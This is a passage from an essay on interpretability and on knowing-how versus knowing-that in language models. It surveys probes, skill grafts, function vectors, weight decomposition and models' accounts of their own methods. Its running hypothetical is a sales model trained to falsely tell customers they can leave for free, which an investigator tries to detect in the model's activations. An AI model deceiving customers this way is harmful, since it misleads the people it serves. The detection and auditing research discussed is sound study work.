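The sales model may have the same problem as the Gemma model. The investigator fitted her probe on ordinary true and false sentences. A model that answers questions honestly should endorse the true ones and reject the false ones, so her probe might be tracking what the model is supposed to say. If so, it would classify "You can leave at any time for free" as true in a sales chat, because training has made that what the model is supposed to say there. Her result could also occur because the model encodes the falsehood non-linearly, encodes it at a layer or token she didn't check, or doesn't encode it at all.

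She can test whether her training data caused the failure by adding sales chats in which the expected answer is false. If she added only those, the probe might learn to recognise salesmanship, so she also needs chats about contracts without an exit fee, where the same promise is true, and true and false sentences from outside sales. She should keep the total number of examples the same, then test the probe on a new subject, such as roaming charges. If it now flags false claims there, the original training data were the problem. This test requires labelled examples of the model saying false things in its sales role. She has them because she already knows about the fee, but someone monitoring a model that no one has caught saying false things would not.

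Checking other layers and tokens takes more computation but no new data. Each token's vector can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so the vector for "You" cannot reflect the rest of the promise, and the falsehood might not show up in the vectors until "free" or the full stop. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 50-token reply has 1,600 places to look, and a few probes will do well by luck. She should choose the best place using one set of chats and confirm it on another. If the probe also succeeded on the second set, it would mean that she had simply looked in the wrong place before.

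If every linear probe fails, she can first use *DirectProbe* (2021) to check whether any line separates the two sets of vectors. It doesn't train a classifier, so it can rule out the possibility that her fitting procedure missed a line. She can then try a small non-linear probe. If that succeeds, it should also do much worse on random labels and on the vectors that enter the first layer, since otherwise the probe may have computed the answer itself. As with Othello, the most convincing evidence would be that editing the activations according to the non-linear code changes the model's sales talk as the code predicts.

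If all these searches fail, the last remaining explanation is that the model doesn't encode the falsehood at all. But their failure is good evidence for this only if they would have found the falsehood had it been there. She could test the searches by training a copy of the model that has to use the fact, for example by rewarding it for promising a free exit only when the contract contains a fee. If her methods find the falsehood in the copy but not in the original, their failure on the original is much stronger evidence that the original doesn't encode it.

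The original model's advice to customers who want to leave cheaply could still show that it has information about the fee. To test whether it uses this information while selling, she can remove the fee from the contract and rerun the sales chats. If the model promises a free exit just as often as before, the promise does not depend on whether it is true, although the model may still encode the fee.

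## Where are skills located inside a neural network?

The investigator could search for the sales skill itself instead of a belief. Suppose the telephone company kept a copy of the model from before its sales training. Training changes only the weights, so whatever the model learned about selling must lie in the differences between the two copies' weights. But there may be billions of differences, and most may have nothing to do with selling.

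### Grafting a skill onto another model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, found a way to pick out the differences that matter. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on 13 tasks, such as deciding whether a review is favourable. For each task they then made a *graft*, a copy of the original model in which a few weights take their fine-tuned values. Each weight in the graft is

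original + m × (fine-tuned − original)

where m is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for all the others. Suppose fine-tuning changed three weights from 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. If the researchers choose only the second, the graft has the weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2.

Nobody can try every choice when there are tens of millions of weights. Panigrahi and colleagues started from the weights that had changed most, although a very small set of these makes a poor graft by itself. They then let each m take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusted all the values together over 100 steps, each time in the direction that reduced the graft's errors on the task. They kept the original and fine-tuned weights fixed.

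Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the total, was enough to come close to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. On single-sentence tasks, the fine-tuned models averaged 92.0% accuracy and the grafted models 91.3%. On tasks that compare two sentences, the averages were 84.3% and 80.9%. The grafted models' confidence also matched their accuracy better, which suggests that some of the changes fine-tuning made to the other weights only fitted quirks of the training data.

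Random sets of weights of the same size did much worse. That comparison is important because, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many methods for explaining networks can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. (The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" that predicted emotions.)

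When Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on several tasks at once, the weights chosen for different tasks hardly overlapped, and those that did tended to belong to similar tasks. Grafting the weights for some of the tasks worked only on those tasks and related ones. In the tiny network that judged sixteen statements, by contrast, every weight helped to produce every answer.

But the 8,500 weights don't contain the whole skill. When the researchers set the remaining weights to zero instead of their original values, the model failed even if they kept 90% of the weights. A graft works because the original model can already process English, and the new weights only direct that ability towards the task. If the investigator grafted a few thousand weights onto the old copy of the sales model and the copy started promising free exits, she would have found what sales training added, but most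 of what makes the promises persuasive would probably have been in the old copy already.

She might not find such a small set. Panigrahi and colleagues got these results with a basic training procedure. With AdamW, which developers of language models use more often, small grafts performed badly unless the researchers had also penalised large total changes to the weights during fine-tuning. So how neatly a skill is localised depends partly on how the model learned it.

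### Neurons with a job

Researchers have also looked for skills in single neurons. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of them. A neuron computes one number, called its activation, from the residual stream. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the result back to the stream.

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang and colleagues (2022) used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few extra vectors to put in front of the text. They found neurons, which they called skill neurons, whose activations on these vectors strongly predicted the right answer, such as "favourable" or "unfavourable". They concluded that these neurons had most likely formed during the model's original training, not during fine-tuning. This fits the grafting results, in which a small change was enough because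 the model already had most of the ability it needed.

Panigrahi and colleagues object that a neuron's activation depends on the input and on many weights elsewhere. A skill neuron or a successful probe may therefore show where the result of a skill appears, rather than where the weights that produce that result are.

Another worry was that single neurons might not mean anything. For years most researchers thought that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, but that view was challenged in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The highest figure from a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started was 1.7%. Many neurons that look incoherent apparently began by detecting one thing and then came to detect related things.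 One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata admits that the 90% depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as a single job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. This neuron helps the model state who wrote the Gospel, but it can hardly express that fact by itself, since it makes the same contribution to a different fact. Shone and Dunlap found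 that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Skills may involve even more neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a newer Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), measured 23 models in a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model must keep to limit the rise in error to 2.9% falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needs for each token rises about twentyfold. A person could understand every neuron in such a model and still not understand how thousands of them together produce a good sales pitch.

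Single neurons are more useful for comparing two versions of a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model. Sales training might likewise have connected existing neurons for reassurance and pricing to signs of hesitation.

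### A vector that makes a model give antonyms

Language models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a capable model writes "late". Since the weights stay the same, the activations must somehow encode that the task is to give opposites.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, isolated such a record and moved it to other prompts. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each, they did this as follows:

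1. They collected prompts like the one above that the model completes correctly, and averaged what each attention head adds to the residual stream at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers ("hot → short, tall → late") so that the examples no longer demonstrated a task.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much more probable the right answer became. If it rose from 5% to 12%, for example, that head's effect was 7 percentage points.
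4. They averaged the effects over many tasks and picked the ten heads with the largest. The sum of these heads' average outputs on antonym prompts is the *function vector* for antonyms.
5. They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a fresh prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

The model then often wrote an antonym, even when nothing in the new prompt called for one. The results below cover six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, French translations and plurals.

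| Model and prompt | Correct without the vector | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, six tasks, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, six tasks, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, six tasks, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-J, antonyms, after "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" | 0.3% | 67.7% |

Todd and colleagues tested only words that the model got right when given ten proper examples, so the percentages measure how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out. With the vector and no examples, GPT-J gave the right antonym for 48.2% of these words, about half of what it achieves with ten examples.

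Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently found something similar in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They describe in-context learning as a process in which the model first compresses the examples into a single vector, then uses that vector to process the new word. Their *task vector* comes from the whole residual stream at the last token, not from selected attention heads. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the extraction prompt does not include the word that researchers later test, so the vector contains no specific information about that word.

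The vector also does more than push the model towards likely answers. Todd and colleagues passed the antonym vector through the model's final step, which converts vectors into words, and the top results were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". They then built a new vector that gave the same top 100 words in almost the same proportions, but it produced the right antonym only 4.8% of the time. The original vector also had little effect when they added it in late layers, as one would expect if the layers between the vector and the output have to compute the answer.

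*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on six newer models, using a simpler vector computed by subtracting the average activations on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with them. With this vector, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right antonym 74% of the time, and the vector worked equally well on prompts worded differently from those used to compute it. However, these prompts already named the task, and Nadaf reports results for the best layer and strength. The average improvement over the same prompts without a vector was 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model.

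Contrary to Nadaf's expectation, a vector sometimes worked even when the answer wasn't readable inside the model. A vector for capital cities, added at layer 4 of 32, let Llama-3.1-8B name the right capital 88% of the time. But when Nadaf applied the model's final step to the activations at each layer, the capital was among the top ten words in at most 5.6% of cases without the vector and 7.8% with it. Ten of the 72 combinations of model and task showed such a gap. A small non-linear probe recovered the answer in five, but nothing Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five.

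The gap may be partly due to scoring. If the model writes an answer as its next token, that answer must be readable after the last layer. But Nadaf counted a capital as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, and looked for it inside the model only as the next token. The results are therefore better evidence that the vector doesn't contain the answer than that the model never represents it.

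### Taking the weights apart

If a function vector only selects a task, the ability to perform it must be in the weights. A graft can show which weights fine-tuning changed, but it can't isolate an ability that a model acquired in its original training. *Weight decomposition* tries to split a single finished network into its mechanisms. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that training writes mechanisms into the weights, so researchers should look for them there. Early versions of the method, such as the one in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), needed too much computation to use on language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a complete language model, though it has only four layers and 67 million weights.

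Their method treats each of the model's tables of weights as a sum of simple parts. Each part has a reading vector and a writing vector. It multiplies each incoming activation by the matching entry in the reading vector, adds the results, and outputs the writing vector multiplied by that sum. Suppose the reading vector is (1, −1) and the writing vector is (0, 3). If the activations are (4, 2), the sum is 2, so the part outputs (0, 6). If they are (2, 2), the sum is 0, so the part outputs (0, 0).

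The method searches for parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering for any one token. Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with about 10,000 parts in use, of which 205 mattered for an average token. To check that the others didn't matter, they searched for the most damaging combinations of them to switch on and off. The decomposed model performed moderately well when this search was short, but a longer search found combinations that made it fail.

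One part responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues changed its writing vector to one that makes the letter "o" more likely, and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. But their edit needed no training and had the effect they predicted from their understanding of the part. The part also resembles tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, since one mechanism handles many different emoticons.

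Even simple skills need many parts. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing ">" a probability of 54.7%. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed two parts, this fell to 4.6%, and other closing marks, such as ")", became more likely. The two parts seem to determine only which bracket to close, and they depend on earlier parts that detect the opening one, so the skill of closing angle brackets isn't stored in those two parts alone. An account with 14 parts predicted the bracket correctly with every other part off, but failed completely when the researchers switched on the most damaging combination of the others. For the same bracket one step earlier, after "u", a more robust account had 162 parts.

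Bushnaq and colleagues also stress that a map of which parts influence which is not yet an explanation. It doesn't give the function that each part computes from its inputs, so nobody could predict what the model will write from the map alone. The other methods have the same limitation. Researchers can graft a skill without understanding how it works, much as a surgeon could transplant a kidney without knowing how it filters blood. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise says that the mechanism behind task vectors is poorly understood, and conjectures that they are weighted sums of the examples in the prompt.

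The method is starting to work on somewhat larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) split GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. Removing one pair of them largely suppressed a known mechanism that helps the model continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". Some other mechanisms remained mixed together.

### Statement, instruction or trigger

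Nadaf's version of the antonym vector is one average minus another, which is also how researchers build the simplest truth probe. It could therefore serve as a probe for whether a prompt has set the model to give antonyms. But the closest English equivalent of the vector seems to be "Give the opposite", which is an instruction and so can't be true or false.

An intellectualist could answer that the vector represents the proposition that the prompt's task is to give opposites. This proposition can be false, as when researchers add the vector to a prompt about something else. The vector also seems to meet Harding's conditions of information, use and possible error. However, knowing what the task is isn't the same as knowing how to do it. H.M., for example, got better at tracing his star although the instructions stayed the same.

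A better candidate for the intellectualist is a proposition about a method, "*this* is a way to find an opposite". On Pavese's account of practical representation, the vector would be like the red button that plays the whole tune. It would stand for a procedure the network can carry out, and so represent a way of doing the task in terms of what the network can do.

The anti-intellectualist reading is closer to how Todd and colleagues describe the vector. They write that it triggers a procedure rather than performing the task itself, and they compare it to a reference that a computer program uses to call one of its own functions. Such a reference doesn't describe how the function works. Nadaf's results also fit this reading. The better a model did on a task without a vector, the better the vector tended to work (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), which suggests that vectors redirect abilities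 the model already has.

Still, an intellectualist can accept that the ability is in the weights, since Pavese's practical representations also depend on operations that the system simply executes. To tell the two readings apart, researchers would have to test whether the model can use the vector for anything besides the task. Someone who knows that an exercise is about opposites can also say what it is about, or notice that "hot → warm" is a mistake. Researchers could add the antonym vector and ask the model to do these things. The vector would be working like a premise if the model's answers improved, but it would look like a trigger if the model just wrote the opposite of the last word in the question.

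Existing results weakly suggest a trigger, although nobody designed the experiments to test this. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the share of completions that contained an antonym rose from 2.4% to 52.7%. A person who believed the task was to give opposites would probably have been puzzled by the word "synonym", but the model still wrote the antonym in just over half of its completions. A weaker intervention might have let the rest of the prompt influence the answer more.

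Being told how to do a task and being shown examples of it may not lead a model to the same internal state. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions and from examples. Both kinds made models better at the task, but they relied on only partly overlapping mechanisms and did not form a common representation. If knowing how to do the task consisted in knowing one proposition, we might expect instructions and examples to both lead to it. Intellectualists can reply that the model represents the same proposition in two ways, as the shopper with the torn bag did, but they would then have to explain what makes it the same proposition when the vectors differ.

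Pavese's version predicts, more specifically, that the procedure breaks down into smaller operations which the network can combine in other ways. Todd and colleagues found some evidence for this. To get a vector for "name the capital of the last country in the list", they took the vector for the capital of the *first* country, added the one for copying the last item and subtracted the one for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples of the combined task. But when the task was to give the opposite of the last word, the same method was right only 7% of the time, compared with 25% with examples. Perhaps the network finds opposites by looking up stored pairs of words, and these lookups have few steps in common. If so, there would hardly be a *way* of finding opposites for the vector to represent, and the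 trigger reading would be more natural.

The investigator could apply the same test to the sales model. She would subtract its average activations in honest chats from its average activations in misleading chats, then add the resulting vector to its activations in a new, honest chat. If the model then promised a free exit, she would know that the vector causes the behaviour. She could then keep the vector in place and ask the model to list the charges in the contract. If it listed the exit fee correctly, the vector would seem to trigger a way of selling without changing what the model takes the contract to contain. If it left the fee out, she would have learned less, because the omission could be part of the sales pitch.

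## Do language models' skills come apart from the facts they can state?

The investigator could also ask the sales model how it sells. Its answer will help her only if models can describe their own methods. Arithmetic is a good test of this, because researchers know which intermediate results each method of adding requires.

### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They broke its activations down into *features*, patterns that become active for recognisable kinds of input, and estimated how strongly each feature contributed to activating the others.

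Two calculations ran side by side. In the rough one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 promoted a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which was exact but dealt only with the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 promoted a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got its answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the features active in the model were the same as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made its answers more accurate.

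The model's account was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9, but the researchers didn't find the carrying. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, calls these results suggestive but not definitive. One wrong answer also can't prove that the model would fail to describe its method under every prompt. Still, the skill seems to be unstated in the sense defined earlier.

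The model's computation could be expressed in propositions such as "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum is near 92". A log of the model's thoughts could have included both, although the model mentioned neither in its explanation.

The same last-digit mechanism also works outside arithmetic. When the model had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which first appeared in 1960, the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This looks like tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, even though citations and arithmetic exercises have little in common on the surface.

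### Rules of thumb and dials

Researchers who studied smaller open models also found methods that aren't taught at school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) copied activations from one sum into another to see which parts of a model affected the answer. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance, and in the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it made all the numbers in that range more likely. When the model was given "226 − 68 =", no single neuron computed 158, but many made it slightly more likely. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Their procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to a heuristic of this kind, though a 60% overlap was enough for a match.

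Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something more orderly in models from the same families. These models represent a number by its position on a line and on four dials. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the number 36 turns the third dial by 3.6 circles, which leaves it pointing at 216°. To add two numbers, the model adds the angles:

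| One turn every | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 numbers | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 numbers | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 numbers | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The position on the line can then rule out 195. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the last dial, so a slightly blurred reading of it would give a rough size, similar to Claude's "near 92". The faster dials would give the exact digit.

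Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the dials by replacing the activations for one number with the values their formula predicted. In GPT-J, this had about 86% of the effect of inserting the real activations. The dials are only part of the explanation, because the formula worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

The two accounts may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 could be reading the third dial. But they differ on how general the skill is, and newer evidence favours the dial account. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses a single mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours, though a separate mechanism for each would also have worked.

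The two groups' results show that a model can add without the schoolbook method. Neither group asked its models how they add, so the results don't show that a model would misdescribe its method.

### The carried 1

Someone who used a probe to check Claude's explanation that it "carried the 1" could easily have found a carry, and would probably have believed the explanation. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes to detect whether a three-digit sum involves a carry, and by layer 19 the probes were right almost every time. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) even uses carries to explain mistakes. If a digit in the answer is one too low, the model has presumably lost a carry.

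Dalton tested whether Olmo-3-7B uses the carry that probes find. The model's developers have published versions from successive stages of its training. In 238 + 147 = 385, losing the carry from the last column should change the 8 to a 7 and leave the other digits unchanged. Dalton chose sums like this and tried to switch the carry inside the model. One method produced exactly the predicted answer for one of 64 pairs of sums at an early stage of training and for eight of 64 at the final stage. A second method never produced it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) likewise found that the neurons responsible for different digit positions work largely independently, with carries probably handled elsewhere.

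So the carry was readable, but nobody has shown that the model uses it to add. Dalton's methods may have changed the wrong activations, or the model may encode the carry in a form that those methods couldn't alter cleanly. The carry may also play no part, since the digits in the prompt already determine it.

The answer may be different when a model writes out its working first. Dalton let Olmo do this and then blocked its access to particular sentences it had written. In the final version of the model, blocking sentences about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking random sentences did. Writing "carry the 1" therefore seems to be part of how this model adds. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, explained its method after answering, so the explanation could not affect the answer. Most of the strongest models now reason in writing before they answer, so what they write is more likely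 to be part of the skill than Claude's explanation was in this test.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Sometimes a skill doesn't need the facts that seem essential to it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of the same type as a language model on ten million simulated solar systems. It saw only lists of positions and learned to predict where each planet would be next, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions match the true values, and 1 is perfect.)

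In the simulations, planets moved according to Newton's law, which says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like this. They reasoned that a network which already keeps track of masses and distances should need only a few examples of forces to work out the rest. So they fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other 99% were poor.

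They then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and did not include distance. When the same program was applied to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times.

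This is a case of skill without the expected law, but the network had learned other facts. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, first identified a handicap in the original set-up. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels, and nothing told it that label 3,000 was next to label 3,001. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary numbers and added some noise during training. They then used linear probes to look for two things, the force on the planet and the shape of its elliptical orbit. The results depended on how many past positions a network could see:

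| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With Newton's law, one can predict a planet's next position from its last two. Johannes Kepler had earlier described orbits as ellipses, without any notion of force, and using his description requires fitting a curve through many positions. The networks with a long memory seem to work in Kepler's way, and they predicted orbits more accurately because noise in single positions affected them less. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so they haven't shown that the networks use the quantities they encode. But it would be a strange coincidence if each network encoded most precisely the quantities that suited its memory.

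If researchers had probed the long-memory network only for forces, they might have concluded that it predicts orbits without representing much about them. The investigator may be making the same mistake by probing only for "this statement is false".

Vafa and colleagues also have evidence about which facts a network is likely to neglect. They took networks that had learned Othello from lists of moves and fine-tuned them to reproduce the board. The networks often produced a wrong board that still allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. They had apparently learned to treat two boards as more alike if both allowed the same moves. The sales model may similarly treat contracts with and without an exit fee alike.

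The orbit network can't state its method because it can't write sentences, so Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. The models mostly did badly, although Newton's law appears often in physics textbooks and surely in their training data. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have been like Ryle's bad chess player, who can recite the right maxim but doesn't think of it when he needs it.

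### Defining a rhyme scheme and using it

A model can also explain a rule correctly but fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it recognises that the word doesn't rhyme.

They argue that exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Somebody who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will give a wrong definition and also write faulty haikus, so a teacher can learn a lot from the definition alone. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person would, a teacher learns much less from its definition.

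Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined 94.2% of them correctly. When a model had given a correct definition, it went on to make these errors:

| Task | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | about 27% (guessing would give 50%) |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
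| Change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group, although they give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of the right answers are also debatable, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

The first task tests factual knowledge more than knowing-how. Someone who judges that a poem isn't a haiku believes a proposition, so a model that can define haikus but misjudges them knows one fact but not another. It resembles Ryle's pupil, who accepts the premises but cannot see what follows from them. The other two tasks are closer to tests of skill, since the model has to make something.

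All seven models are old by now, and the study itself shows signs that newer models are more consistent. Each model had to produce an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later judge in a separate conversation whether it was one. On a scale where 0 means that a model always agreed with itself and 1 means that it did no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 was worse than GPT-4o at the editing tasks, failing slightly more than half of them.

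*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports a similar gap for an even simpler skill. Claude Sonnet 4 explained how to compare decimals digit by digit, and correctly concluded in its worked example that 9.90 is larger than 9.11. But it didn't reliably compare decimals itself.

### Right reasoning, wrong button

Definitions are general, so a model might fail because it can't tell how one applies to a particular case. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ruled out that explanation in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* by having a model work out the best action in that case before it acted.

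The model, Gemma2 27B, played a game with several buttons, each of which gives random rewards that vary around its own average. A player who always presses the button with the best average so far may never discover a better one. Under a standard solution, the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, the player adds a bonus to each button's observed average, with larger bonuses for buttons pressed less often, and presses the button with the highest total. Suppose green has averaged 0.5 over many presses and has a bonus of 0.1, while red has averaged 0.3 over two presses and has a bonus of 0.6. Green's total is 0.6 and red's is 0.9, so the player presses red.

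Schmied and colleagues told the model to write out this rule, calculate the totals and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. In those cases, it still pressed the right button only 21% of the time and usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%, or 64% according to the paper's introduction).

This seems to be the clearest case of statement without skill, because the model had just worked out the fact it needed. But it mostly failed only at trying new buttons. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the UCB rule, so it could act on what it knew about familiar buttons. Training smaller Gemma models with rewards for winning made them explore more, and an extra reward for trying new buttons helped further. Schmied and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of the time or those of late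 2026.

An intellectualist can accept this result by saying that the model knew which button the rule recommended but didn't know, in a practical way, how to follow the rule. The result also matters to anyone who monitors models, because correct written reasoning doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it.

### Telling a model how

Some tests of language models use Ryle's distinction explicitly. In *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave 32 models questions from 13 datasets, with either declarative hints, which listed the relevant facts, or procedural hints, which gave a plan for solving the problem. A hint's score was the share of errors it removed, so one that reduced a model's error rate from 40% to 30% would score 0.25. Facts helped more than plans on ten of the datasets, while plans helped more on the other three, which were two sets of elementary arithmetic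 problems and one of commonsense questions.

However, a written plan is still a set of sentences, like the swimming instructor's advice, so the experiment measured how much models gain from being *told* how to do something, not whether they know how.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compares the strategies models describe with what they do in simulated markets where sellers compete over location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only one of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and in one of five conditions it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, 25.9% of the time. The paper says that this closes the gap, but it also lists a gap of 14.8% for the same condition. The model seems to have often described a correct strategy without carrying one out, and carried one out in other cases without describing one, which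 would not show up in the overall rates.

*InvestPhilBench* (2026), which tests whether models can apply the rules of expert investors such as Warren Buffett, found that weaker models scored much lower when using the rules than when describing them. The strongest models showed a gap between only two of the benchmark's measures. *Evaluating and Understanding Declarative and Procedural Knowledge in Language Models* (2026), a University of Washington doctoral thesis, found that it remains difficult to predict how well a model will perform a task from the task's instructions.

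### Models that can describe what training did to them

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as making risky choices, but never described it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained this way called itself "risk-seeking" when asked about its attitude to lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, trained on code with security flaws, could state "The code I write is insecure".

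Plunkett and colleagues obtained more precise reports. They trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. When choosing a flat, for example, a model might give rent twice as much weight as distance to work. The model could report its weights accurately without seeing its own choices, and extra training improved its reports.

*Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether what models say about their own behaviour is only what any model would guess. It trained models to predict their own behaviour and compared them with other models trained on the same data. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other models did. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

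These results show that a model trained only on examples can learn something it can put into words, so we can't assume that it is unable to describe a trained behaviour. They don't contradict the addition case, because "I am risk-seeking" describes what a model tends to do, whereas Claude was wrong about how it adds. A person can likewise know that she is good at catching balls and be mistaken about where she looks while catching them. Plunkett's models came closer to describing a method, because the weights show what their choices depend on, but many different calculations could produce the same weights.

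These self-descriptions may involve little self-knowledge. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced them with the smallest possible adapter, an addition to a model's weights with one reading vector and one writing vector, like the parts in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition. Adding one fixed vector to the activations had largely the same effect. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' explanation that this kind of fine-tuning works much like adding the same vector regardless of the prompt.

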